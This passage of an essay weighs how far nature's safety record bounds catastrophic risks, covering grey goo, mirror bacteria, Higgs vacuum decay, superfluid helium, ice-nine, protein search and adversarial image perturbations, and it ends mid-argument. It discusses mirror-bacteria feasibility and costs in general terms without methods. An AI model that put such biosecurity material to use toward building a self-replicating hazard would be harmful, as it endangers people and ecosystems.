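The best-known fear about runaway replicators comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves out of whatever they found. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria that could digest anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo, and Drexler warned that a simple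 laboratory accident could start it. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas quotes the warning and makes a first attempt to quantify it.

### What stops bacteria

The usual reply to Drexler is that bacteria are already tiny self-copying machines, and they haven't consumed everything in billions of years. They multiply fast enough to do so. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and the fastest kinds copy themselves every 15 to 20 minutes. At one doubling every 20 minutes, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh all life on Earth after 102 doublings, or 34 hours.

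Freitas cites an estimate that 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria are alive today. If each divides once every five years on average, and numbers have been similar for 3.5 billion years, there have been about 3.5 × 10³⁹ divisions. Any of them could have produced a mutant that ate the biosphere, but none did, so the rule of three puts the chance of such a mutant below about 10⁻³⁹ per division. A laboratory that grew a trillion random mutants would have less than about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of making one.

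Like the cosmic-ray limits, this limit covers only trials similar to those that have occurred in nature, in this case small random changes to existing bacteria. If the anthropic shadow is real, the limit is weaker still. To judge whether it applies to a designed replicator, we need to know what stopped the natural ones.

Energy is one constraint on runaway replicators. Most rock holds little usable chemical energy, which is why it doesn't burn, so a replicator at the Earth's surface has to live mainly on sunlight or on other living things. By Freitas's figures, the living matter on a square metre of land holds about 10⁸ joules, roughly as much as the visible sunlight that falls there in ten clear days. A replicator that ate all of it would then have to live on sunlight, as plants do. Even if it covered all the land and captured sunlight with 30 percent efficiency, it would take about 2.6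 years to build up a mass equal to that of all life today.

Replicators also need the right atoms in the right proportions to make copies. In parts of the open ocean, for example, plankton have light and water but too little iron to keep growing.

Single-celled predators also eat bacteria, and viruses kill roughly a fifth of the ocean's bacteria every day. When one kind of bacterium becomes common, the viruses and predators that attack it usually multiply as well. Competition slows a newcomer further, because other microbes are normally already eating whatever it could eat.

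A microbe that could eat everything would escape some of this competition, but it would have to use energy and materials to make many different enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, and different foods need different ones. The fastest-growing bacteria digest only a few kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity. Much of the living matter on land is wood, and the fungi that can digest it often take years to rot a log.

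Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* applies the bacterial limits directly to Drexler's machines, which could not travel far without a ride and would run out of raw material. This is reasonable for energy and materials, which any replicator needs. It is less reasonable for enemies. Predators and viruses attack what they have evolved to attack, so a machine made of unfamiliar materials might have no enemies at first. (Biologists have a similar worry about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones.)

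### Two hours or twenty months

Freitas asked how fast grey goo could spread if its makers had solved the engineering problems. He estimated that the simplest suitable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and have roughly the same mass as the smallest cells that can live independently. He used Drexler's work on how quickly molecular arms could move atoms to estimate a minimum copying time of about 100 seconds.

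The machines would consist largely of carbon, which makes up 23 percent of living matter by weight. Freitas therefore assumed that they could turn at most 23 percent of the biosphere into copies and would leave the rest as sludge. Starting from one machine, the total mass would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100 seconds, and the time needed is

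100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds

This is a little over two hours. If each machine instead has to be complete before it starts copying, the population doubles every 100 seconds, and 109 doublings take about three hours.

These figures assume that nothing else limits growth. They also assume an implausible combination of abilities, because the smallest cells depend on a rich supply of ready-made nutrients, whereas Freitas's machine can digest any living thing. By his estimate, the wind would take about a month to spread the machines around the world from a single starting point, although starting in many places would shorten this. A shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times longer in the designs he considered, stretching the two hours to about three and a half days, though better designs might need less sulphur.

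Freitas considered heat a much tighter limit. He took from Drexler an estimate that building such machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. For the whole biosphere, that comes to

(5 × 10¹⁵ kg) × (10⁸ J/kg) = 5 × 10²³ J

The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. In Freitas's model, a planet that is 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Getting rid of the heat therefore takes

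(5 × 10²³) ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. He chose 4°C because he thought that climate monitoring would immediately detect a change of about that size. The goo could work faster if the planet got hotter. It could finish in about two weeks if the surface reached the boiling point of water, but beyond that it would boil the living things it fed on.

The model leaves out greenhouse gases, which would make the warming worse. It also assumes that the heat stays near the surface. In principle, the oceans and land could absorb the heat from burning the entire biosphere and warm by only about 0.01°C, but Freitas argues that the heat would build up around the goo because still air conducts it poorly.

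Goo that worked slowly enough to avoid noticeable warming would also have to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas estimates that this would require removing between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year. He concludes that fast goo would be detectable by its heat, and that slow goo would leave plenty of time to find and destroy it.

### Why the heat limit is weak

The computer scientist Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the arithmetic but rejected the reassuring conclusion. The 20-month scenario assumes that the goo grows slowly to avoid detection, but people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. Goo that did not need to stay hidden could grow faster and give off more heat. Freitas gives about seven months for the main phase of growth if the average surface temperature is allowed to reach 27°C.

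Finney also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler had meant for machines whose designers were not trying to save energy. The figure for plants is already about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought that 0.1 was possible in theory. The time is proportional to the heat released, so at 10 megajoules per kilogram it would fall from seven months to three weeks.

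Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, argued that Freitas was wrong to base his heat limit on converting living matter into machines, because cutting it into pieces would be just as deadly and might take much less energy. If the goo turned a tenth of what it destroyed into copies of itself and stored the rest, it could destroy living matter ten times as fast while producing the same heat. McCluskey added that it might move heat away from where it was feeding.

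The effects of the two objections multiply. If the machines released a tenth of the heat per kilogram and converted a tenth as much matter, Freitas's figure would fall a hundredfold, from 20 months to about six days.

Both critics also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. McCluskey pointed out that early detection is often not enough to prevent major damage from epidemics, wildfires or invasions. One of Freitas's proposed defences would use about 10²¹ microscopic robots to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney observed that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the goo it was supposed to defeat was less efficient than a plant.

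Heat limits how fast any replicator can spread, whatever it is made of, but slowing the spread to a matter of days would give little protection. The case against grey goo therefore depends mostly on whether anyone could build something that spreads better than bacteria.

### Could a machine outdo a cell?

The physicist Richard Jones doubts it because ordinary engineering works badly at the scale of molecules, as he explains in his 2004 *Physics World* article "The future of nanotechnology". At that scale, water resists movement much more strongly, surfaces stick together, and constant collisions with other molecules shake every part. Cells exploit these conditions. Their proteins assemble themselves with the help of the collisions and work by changing shape, whereas the collisions would hinder rigid gears and bearings.

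Grey goo would therefore require people to design an artificial form of life that is better adapted to the Earth than natural life. Jones thought this unrealistic for at least the next 20 years, and 22 years later nobody has done it. He accepts that evolution may not always find the best possible solution, but would be very surprised if people could do better.

A more detailed version of this argument considers the alternatives to a cell one at a time. Tiny metal parts would corrode quickly, and most metals are too scarce in nature for rapid copying. A machine with a vacuum inside would leak whenever it took in material. Assembling diamond requires highly reactive chemicals that would damage the rest of the machinery, and a machine with a diamond shell would have trouble opening it to reproduce. To pick the right molecules out of a mixture and make them react, the machine would need parts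 that can grip and change shape, as enzymes do. Enzymes need water and moderate temperatures, and the machine would need a way to make more of them, which would make it more or less a cell, with a cell's limits.

There may also be little room to improve on a cell's efficiency. The physicist Jeremy England estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics requires for it to copy itself as fast as it does.

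These are serious engineering difficulties, but they do not prove that a better replicator is impossible. A solution might require changing several parts of the design at once, which engineers can do and evolution generally cannot. Evolution mostly moves by small steps, each of which has to be useful, or at least not very harmful, when it happens. In a giraffe, a nerve to the voice box runs all the way down the neck into the chest and back up again. It follows a route inherited from fish, in which the path was short, and no series of small improvements has straightened it out. So a design can be missing from nature because evolution had no way to reach it, and not because it works badly. (How much of the range of possible proteins life has explored is a separate question.)

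Another reply, from Nielsen, is that life itself has already covered a planet in this way. This is better evidence that replicators can fill an empty planet than that a new replicator can take over an inhabited one. The first living things had no established competitors, whereas grey goo would have to displace organisms that already occupy almost every habitat.

### Oxygen and frogs

Microbes have changed a planet that was already full of life. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when the gas began to accumulate as a waste product of cyanobacteria. These microbes had evolved a way to split water using sunlight, whereas earlier microbes that lived on sunlight needed scarcer ingredients, such as hydrogen or dissolved iron. The oxygen was poisonous to many other microbes. It may also have cooled the planet severely by removing methane, a greenhouse gas, from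 the air.

One new piece of chemistry had therefore removed a limit on growth that had held back every earlier microbe of this kind, and neither predators nor competitors prevented a global change. But volcanic gases and dissolved iron absorbed much of the oxygen at first, so it probably took millions of years to build up. Some microbes adapted to oxygen, and others survived in places without it, such as deep mud, where their descendants still live.

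Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe the oxygen killed off, because microbes rarely leave fossils that scientists can tell apart. The same problem limits what we know about most of the history of life, when nearly every living thing was microscopic. A microbe could have overrun the oceans for a thousand years and then died back without leaving a trace geologists would recognize. The biosphere's survival therefore shows that no replicator has ever consumed everything, but it is much weaker evidence that none has caused a shorter disaster.

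The amphibian chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, is a much faster case, and it happened within living memory. The fungus grows in the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Their skin controls the water and salts in their bodies, so a severe infection can stop the heart. The fungus probably came from East Asia, where local amphibians had lived with it for a long time. In the twentieth century, people carried it across oceans, largely through the trade in live amphibians, to species that had no resistance. Biologists have linked it to declines in about 500 species and presume that about 90 of these are extinct, although some researchers dispute how many of the declines it caused.

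A disease that kills its hosts often fades away as they become scarce, but the chytrid fungus can keep spreading in a pond after one kind of frog has almost disappeared. This is because it infects hundreds of species, some of which carry it without becoming very ill, and it can survive for a time in water.

Oceans had kept the fungus away from most of its victims, so their earlier survival was partly due to distance rather than biological resistance. People have removed much of that protection by moving animals, plants and soil around the world. The long record of survival before global trade therefore overstates how well living things would resist a new replicator today.

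The damage was still limited. Ninety species is about 1 percent of all amphibian species, and some of the affected populations have begun to recover. But the example also shows that the biosphere is a poor stand-in for a civilization, because it can survive much greater losses. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is the death of 15 percent of one species, humans. Losing 90 species hardly changes the total mass of living things, and life has continued even though more than 99 percent of all species that have ever existed are extinct.

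### Selection for reproduction

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. It favours killing only when that helps the killer reproduce, as when a predator eats its prey. A microbe that used energy to kill organisms without benefiting would normally lose out to relatives that used the same energy to copy themselves. One that destroyed its entire food supply would die out too. Natural selection has therefore tested enormous numbers of replicators that are good at spreading, but it has done little to refine any for destruction for its own sake.

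Designers can choose a different goal. In *Exploiting evolution for nanotechnology*, Kevin Bullis, then a graduate student at MIT, asked Jones about viruses that researchers were evolving in the laboratory to assemble transistors. Jones replied that engineers decide what counts as fitness, and that something optimized for a human purpose is unlikely to do well in the wild. Bullis then asked what would happen if somebody made survival in the wild the goal. Jones could not rule that out, but he considered it a remote danger and was much more worried about people modifying existing organisms.

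A replicator could also devastate a civilization without lasting long in evolutionary terms. Ten years could be enough, even if the strain then starved or lost to its competitors.

### Which replicators the record counts against

The biosphere's survival is the strongest evidence against the possibility that an ordinary bacterium could mutate by chance into one that consumes the whole biosphere. The upper limit on the probability of this, 10⁻³⁹ per cell division, is rough, but the danger would still be negligible if the limit were a billion billion times higher.

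Accidental grey goo is also very unlikely, but mainly for engineering reasons. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on five abilities that goo would need in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, store and read its own blueprint, break down random chemicals into usable parts, and build copies of itself from those parts. A machine in a factory needs few of these abilities, and nobody would add the rest by mistake. *Grey Goo Requires AI* argues that the machines would also need powerful built-in AI to overcome human control and assemble themselves in many different surroundings. Bacteria copy themselves without intelligence, but no single kind can live everywhere.

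Drexler later reached a similar view about accidents. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but no longer thought large-scale molecular manufacturing needed self-copying machines. Engineers therefore have little reason to build anything close to grey goo.

The biosphere's survival is only moderate evidence against a replicator deliberately designed to take it over. Such a replicator would still need energy and materials, and being able to eat everything would probably make it less efficient at eating any one thing. But it could combine features that evolution never had a way to combine, and it might have no predators at first. The rise of oxygen shows that one new piece of chemistry can remove a limit that had seemed universal.

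The biosphere's survival is hardly any evidence against the possibility of a replicator that severely harms one species. Such a replicator does not need to eat everything or outcompete bacteria, and it can die out afterwards. The biosphere has survived many extinctions of individual species, including some that a single fungus caused within a few decades.

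## Things nature has never tried

A natural record limits only the probability of events like those it contains. Its coverage is the range of designs or conditions that its trials include. Even an enormous number of harmless trials gives no reassurance about designs or conditions outside that range.

Suppose a record contains n harmless trials, and let q be the probability that a new event falls outside its coverage. Inside the coverage, the rule of three limits the chance of disaster to 3/n. Outside it, the chance could be anything up to 1. So, roughly,

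P(disaster) < (1 − q) × 3/n + q

If q is 1 in 1,000, the 3.5 × 10³⁹ cell divisions in the history of bacteria give a limit of 1 in 1,000, and another billion years of harmless bacteria would not lower it. The formula resembles the one Ord and colleagues use for flawed safety arguments, but here the limit can be weak even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, still called such organisms hypothetical in November.

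Ordinary bacteria can't mutate into mirror bacteria. A mutation changes the order of the units in a cell's DNA, but not their handedness. The parts of a cell also have to fit each other, so a single reversed part would usually be useless. Evolution would have to reverse everything at once, but it works in small steps. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) therefore concludes that mirror life cannot arise from existing life. If so, none of those 3.5 × 10³⁹ divisions was a trial of a mirror cell.

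In December 2024, they warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The article had 38 authors and came with a technical report of almost 300 pages. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells inspect and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

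Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. If it responded too weakly to mirror bacteria, they might multiply in the body without being specially adapted to their host. Adamala and colleagues therefore fear that one strain could infect many species. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, quote the technical report's warning that such organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction".

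Part of the biosphere's record still applies to mirror bacteria. In isolation, a mirror bacterium would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on, so it would face the same limits on energy, raw materials and heat. But the record is much weaker evidence of how well natural enemies would control it.

Biologists disagree most clearly about whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. Many nutrients are handed, and a mirror cell would be worse at using them. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. John Glass, one of the *Science* authors, says that many of them had also expected mirror bacteria to starve outside the laboratory. They changed their minds after concluding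 that the environment contains enough nutrients without handedness.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the population of an ordinary bacterium is steady, so that deaths balance divisions. Let e be the share of those deaths caused by enemies that could not attack a mirror version, and let g be the mirror version's rate of division as a fraction of the ordinary rate. If other causes of death stay the same, the mirror version spreads when

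g > 1 − e

If such enemies cause half of all deaths, the mirror version can spread while dividing at just over half the normal speed, but if they cause only a tenth, it has to divide more than 90 percent as fast. Ellington expects the mirror version to divide slowly compared with the normal one, while Adamala and colleagues think these enemies could cause a large enough share of deaths in some environments to make up for it. Nobody can measure the relative speed or the share of deaths directly without a mirror bacterium.

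The immune system might also do better than the warning suggests. *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025), a set of workshop slides, lists some defences that do not depend on handedness. These should still work against mirror cells, though perhaps more slowly, and it is unknown whether they would be fast enough.

Most of the researchers who issued the warning say they were sceptical at first, and Katarzyna Adamala had been working towards mirror cells herself. This makes their concern more credible, but it doesn't substitute for experiments that haven't been done.

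### Official assessments and the cost of a mirror cell

The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on an expert meeting, advises policymakers to distinguish between individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines, and anything that can copy itself. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

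This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the WHO document relies heavily on the *Science* article and repeats some of its wording. A workshop in Washington in September 2025 showed more disagreement. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which summarizes individual speakers' views rather than a consensus, participants thought much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. They did not know whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, whether predators would eat them, or how quickly an immune system would respond. Tests of mirror molecules could partly answer the last question without anyone building a mirror cell.

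Some participants also asked whether mirror organisms, or signs of them, might already exist unnoticed. Finding one would supply part of the missing record, and would be reassuring if the organism had long lived alongside ordinary life.

Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium cheaply. Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. James Smith, who directs a fund that supports discussion of the risks, estimated $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The lower figure is 50,000 times the $10,000 in Nielsen's question to the oracle, but about a fortieth of the Manhattan Project's cost. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026)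 reports that no research group is known to be trying to make one.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who also co-wrote the *Science* article, is less reassured by the timescale. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from work that scientists have already published. Finishing would be much harder than starting, and no one has yet overcome the main obstacles.

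Mirror bacteria are therefore not an easy catastrophic technology today. They could become one, because the cost of making them depends on the state of biology rather than on any physical law. The UN board warns that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try. The first mirror bacterium would also cost far more than later ones, since bacteria copy themselves and other laboratories could repeat a method that worked.

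### A thousand Higgs bosons at once

Cosmic rays put a very strong limit on the chance that a particle collision will trigger vacuum decay. But *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) describes a trigger that cosmic-ray collisions have almost certainly never produced.

The Higgs field fills all of space and gives many particles their mass. Its present state is like a ball resting in a valley. Current theory, extended to energies far beyond any experiment, suggests that a deeper valley lies on the other side of a hill, which would make vacuum decay possible. The best measurements put the top of the hill at about 10 million TeV, but within their uncertainties it could be much higher, or there might be no deeper valley.

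To start the decay, something would have to push the field over the hill throughout a small region, creating a bubble. The bubble keeps growing if it is large enough; otherwise the surrounding field pulls it back and it dissolves. Strumia calculates that the least energetic bubble that could grow contains about 500 joules, less than it takes to lift an adult one metre. But this energy would have to fit into a space billions of times narrower than a proton, in the form of at least about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field, with roughly a million TeV each.

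Two colliding particles could have enough total energy, but that energy would have to turn into about 1,000 bosons in the right arrangement. Strumia finds that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of bosons required. As a rough guide, e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, the chance of getting heads on about 1,440 coin tosses in a row.

Some physicists had suggested that collisions might produce large numbers of Higgs bosons much more readily than this, in which case cosmic rays would have tested the danger. Strumia reviews later calculations and concludes that the exponential suppression remains.

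Strumia also argues that cosmic rays have probably collided far more often than earlier safety studies assumed. Those studies counted collisions in open space, but cosmic rays may be much more crowded near the objects that accelerate them, such as strongly magnetic neutron stars. This could raise the number of the most energetic collisions by up to 60 powers of ten. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, the total is below about 10⁶⁹. Multiplying by the rough probability above gives the expected number of times that these collisions would have triggered the decay:

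10⁶⁹ × 10⁻⁴³⁴ = 10⁻³⁶⁵

So we would expect cosmic rays to have done no damage even if the vacuum is unstable, which means their harmlessness is almost no evidence that it is stable. A simultaneous collision of about 1,000 cosmic rays might be a better test, but Strumia estimates that none has ever happened at the required energies.

This is reassuring for ordinary colliders, because they also collide particles a few at a time and the same tiny probability applies. But we can't infer from the number of cosmic-ray collisions what would happen if someone deliberately brought the bosons together.

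Nobody is close to being able to do that. A million TeV is about 70,000 times the total energy of a collision at the LHC's design energy, and 10,000 times that of a collision at the proposed 100 TeV collider. At that energy a Higgs boson would typically travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre before decaying, and about 1,000 of them would have to meet at one point within that distance. If a machine produced many other particles along with them, the heat would tend to stabilize the vacuum. In 2026 Strumia added a simulation of a second approach, which uses streams of electrons but requires even more energy per particle. Strumia calls these schemes futuristic and unrealistic.

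The energy needed could be lower. Detering, Enguita and colleagues (2025), in *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound*, describe theories in which undiscovered particles bring the instability down to around 1 TeV, within the range of present colliders. Strumia thinks the decay would still be hard to trigger because it would require coordinating so many particles. Vacuum decay is therefore a very poor candidate for an easy catastrophic technology, even though cosmic rays do not rule out every way of causing it.

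### Colder than anywhere in nature

The coldest known natural place is the Boomerang Nebula, a cloud of expanding gas about one degree above absolute zero. Since the 1990s physicists have cooled small clouds of atoms to less than a millionth of a degree. At these temperatures some kinds of atoms form a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which they all share a single quantum state. As far as anyone knows, no natural process has ever made atoms this cold, so there was no natural precedent to suggest that the first experiments were safe.

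In 2001 physicists in Colorado used a magnetic field to make the atoms of a rubidium condensate attract one another. The cloud shrank, then threw out some of its atoms in a tiny explosion that the physicists called a "Bosenova". Before the LHC started, some people worried that the helium in its cooling system might explode in the same way on a huge scale. The LHC holds more than 100 tonnes of helium, much of it at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. At this temperature helium is a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction and has some of the properties of a condensate. The Boomerang Nebula is slightly colder, but no known natural place contains tonnes of superfluid helium.

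Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath examined the worry in *There is no explosion risk associated with superfluid Helium in the LHC cooling system* (2008). They had no record of natural events to rely on, so they looked at how the atoms would have to behave for the helium to explode. The rubidium experiment worked because a magnetic field can change how rubidium atoms interact. Ordinary helium atoms lack the magnetism that makes this possible, and they repel one another at short distances. Fairbairn and McElrath found nothing in known physics to suggest that the helium could explode catastrophically.

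There is also a more general reason to doubt that extreme cold could start a runaway process. A state that exists only near absolute zero breaks down when it touches anything warmer. To spread, it would have to cool its surroundings or set off a reaction that could continue at higher temperatures. Nobody has proposed a plausible reaction of this kind. Like the calculations about igniting the atmosphere, this argument cannot rule out a mechanism that nobody has imagined.

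Experiments build their own safety record. If physicists had made a million harmless condensates, the rule of three would put the risk from the next similar one below three in a million. This limit is far weaker than those from cosmic rays, and no such record existed when physicists had to decide whether to make the first condensate.

### The planet of magnesium sand

Nielsen's imaginary planet of metal sand shows that a long record can mislead people who don't know what it leaves out. The metal is magnesium, which a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite, but the inhabitants have never seen it burn.

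Suppose an inhabitant tried to estimate the danger of fire from the planet's history. If the planet had gone 4.5 billion years without a fire, the rule of three would put the chance of a natural one below about 1 in 1.5 billion a year. That bound would be correct for natural fires, but it would not apply to the first laboratory that made oxygen and an intense spark. Until then, the inhabitants would be safe mainly because they did not understand the chemistry.

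The example needs an unusually quiet planet. Lightning, lava and meteorites can all be very hot, and on most planets one of them would probably have ignited the sand long ago. If the inhabitants had seen meteorites strike the sand and the fire had failed to spread, their record would be useful. On Earth, lightning and impacts have repeatedly exposed air, water, rock and living things to extreme heat, which makes a fire of this kind much less plausible here. But natural events have tested far fewer of the delicate arrangements that heat would destroy.

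A similar gap can exist even for a substance as common as water. Nielsen discusses ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He doesn't suggest that ice-nine is likely, only that its absence from nature is weaker evidence against it than it seems. People sometimes argue that if ice-nine were easy to make, it would have formed by chance and nobody would be here. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them, and someone who understood water well would not have to search at random.

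### No record is not a warning

Being new does not in itself make something dangerous. People have made many things that never existed in nature, such as nylon and computer chips, and most of them could not start a runaway process. Mirror bacteria are worrying because biologists can describe how they might spread and why familiar defences might fail, whereas nobody can give a comparable reason to fear ultracold atoms, which are just as unnatural.

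If a disaster could not have happened naturally, its absence from nature should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a deliberate attempt would be. Suppose someone thinks a new kind of experiment has a 1 percent chance of being catastrophic, then dismisses the danger because no such catastrophe has occurred in nature over a long period. If it turns out that nothing like the experiment has ever occurred naturally, the estimate should return to 1 percent, and it should go higher only if there is another reason to think the experiment dangerous.

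## Deliberate search compared with chance

Nielsen argued that the absence of ice-nine from nature is weak evidence about what someone who understood water could make. Ask a Mathematician (2012), a question-and-answer website, considers the absence stronger evidence, because if the Earth's water could turn solid at room temperature, it almost certainly would have done so long ago. The surface water on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, froze naturally because conditions there suit ordinary ice.

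A rough calculation shows how large a seed of ice-nine the survival of the oceans can rule out. The oceans hold about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules, and each shifts against its neighbours about a trillion times a second, which makes nearly 10⁷⁶ small rearrangements over four billion years. Suppose every molecule in a seed had to take one particular position out of ten. Chance would have produced a 50-molecule seed about 10²⁶ times, so the survival of the oceans would be excellent evidence that no such seed exists. But the expected number of 100-molecule seeds would be only 10⁻²⁴, so the survival of the oceans would be no evidence against them.

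This calculation leaves out the tendency of molecules to stay in a stable arrangement once they lock into it. A growing crystal therefore keeps the parts that are already right, so some crystals can form in nature far faster than they would by chance alone. This makes ice-nine less plausible than the calculation suggests.

### A hidden string of 100 bits

A lock that opens for only one string of 100 zeros and ones has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Someone who learns only that each guess was wrong has to try them one by one.

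Suppose the lock also displays the number of correct bits. The searcher enters any string and then changes the first bit. If the number rises, the new bit is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Doing this for every bit opens the lock in about 100 guesses, because each rise or fall eliminates about half of the remaining strings. Without the display, a wrong guess eliminates only one string out of 10³⁰.

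Much cruder feedback also helps a great deal. In the table, the display shows only how many blocks of bits are entirely correct, and the searcher works on one block at a time.

| What the display counts | Most guesses needed | Time at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only the whole string | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |
| Correct halves (50 bits each) | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 71 years |
| Correct fifths (20 bits each) | 5.2 million | 5 seconds |
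| Correct tenths (10 bits each) | 10,231 | 0.01 seconds |
| Correct single bits | 101 | 0.0001 seconds |

Understanding can replace feedback. If the searcher knew from theory what 60 of the bits must be, only 2⁴⁰ strings would remain, and the same machine could try them all in 13 days without any score.

Most real problems are harder than the lock because their parts interact. Changing one part of a design often alters which other parts work, so a searcher who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre design. The score may also be wrong and lead the searcher to the wrong string.

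### How much has life tried?

Proteins pose a real search problem of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of length 100. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored* (Dryden, Thomson and White, 2008) estimates how many of these chains life has had time to try.

For an upper limit, they took 10³⁰ bacteria with 10⁴ genes each and assumed that every gene was unique and turned into a completely new one every year for four billion years:

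10³⁰ × 10⁴ × (4 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10⁴³

The paper's lower limit for the number of chains life has tried is 4 × 10²¹. It should probably be smaller, since the paper's stated assumptions, a billion species that each change one sequence a year, give 4 × 10¹⁸. Even the upper limit is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ of the possible chains. If each chain did something different, life would have tried almost none of the possible functions.

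Dryden and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading, because a great many chains do the same job. The identity of most amino acids in a protein hardly matters. In one extreme simplification, a chain's shape depends only on which of its amino acids attract water and which repel it. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, the same number as in the lock example and far below the upper limit. If only 33 positions on the surface matter, there are fewer than 10¹⁰ patterns. All natural proteins seem to use only a few thousand basic shapes. Dryden and colleagues therefore think it quite plausible that life has explored all the useful proteins.

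If they are right, a protein designer has much less left to search than the figure of 10¹³⁰ suggests. But proteins with the same basic shape can have many different functions. Natural selection also favored proteins that helped organisms reproduce, so a protein that could do something no organism needed would usually have disappeared, leaving that ability unknown. And all these trials used left-handed amino acids, so none of them tested the parts of a mirror bacterium.

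The two-type simplification has also helped people design proteins not found in nature. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* describes three decades of work by a group that fixed only the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids and varied the rest. Many of the resulting proteins folded into stable shapes, and some sped up chemical reactions. This supports Dryden and colleagues' claim that a simple pattern is often enough for folding. It also suggests that working proteins can be very different from natural ones. The group argues that evolution has explored only proteins similar to a limited number of ancestors, because new proteins evolve by small changes to old ones.

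Nobody can settle the question by checking which protein sequences life has tried. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* assembled about 19.4 billion distinct sequences, but *Percolation in protein sequence space* cites an estimate that 10³⁴ exist today.

Protein engineers rarely search blindly. According to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, they usually begin with a protein that already does the desired job slightly, then test nearby variants for improvement. This works because useful proteins tend to have useful neighbours, which natural selection also depends on. AI models now add to what engineers learn from these tests. According to Nielsen, models that predict a protein's structure from its sequence have become accurate enough to be useful in design, though they still have significant limits.

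### Random noise and chosen changes

Experiments on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, provide a direct comparison of random and deliberate change. By the mid-2010s researchers knew that these programs handled random noise well but could mislabel a picture after a tiny, carefully chosen change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how large the difference should be.

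A picture is a list of d numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with d dimensions. A boundary separates the points that the program labels "cauliflower" from those it labels "artichoke". The smallest change that alters the label goes straight towards the boundary. Call its length r. A change in a random direction spreads its length over all d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of it points towards the boundary. It therefore has to be about √d times as long:

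random change needed ≈ √d × r

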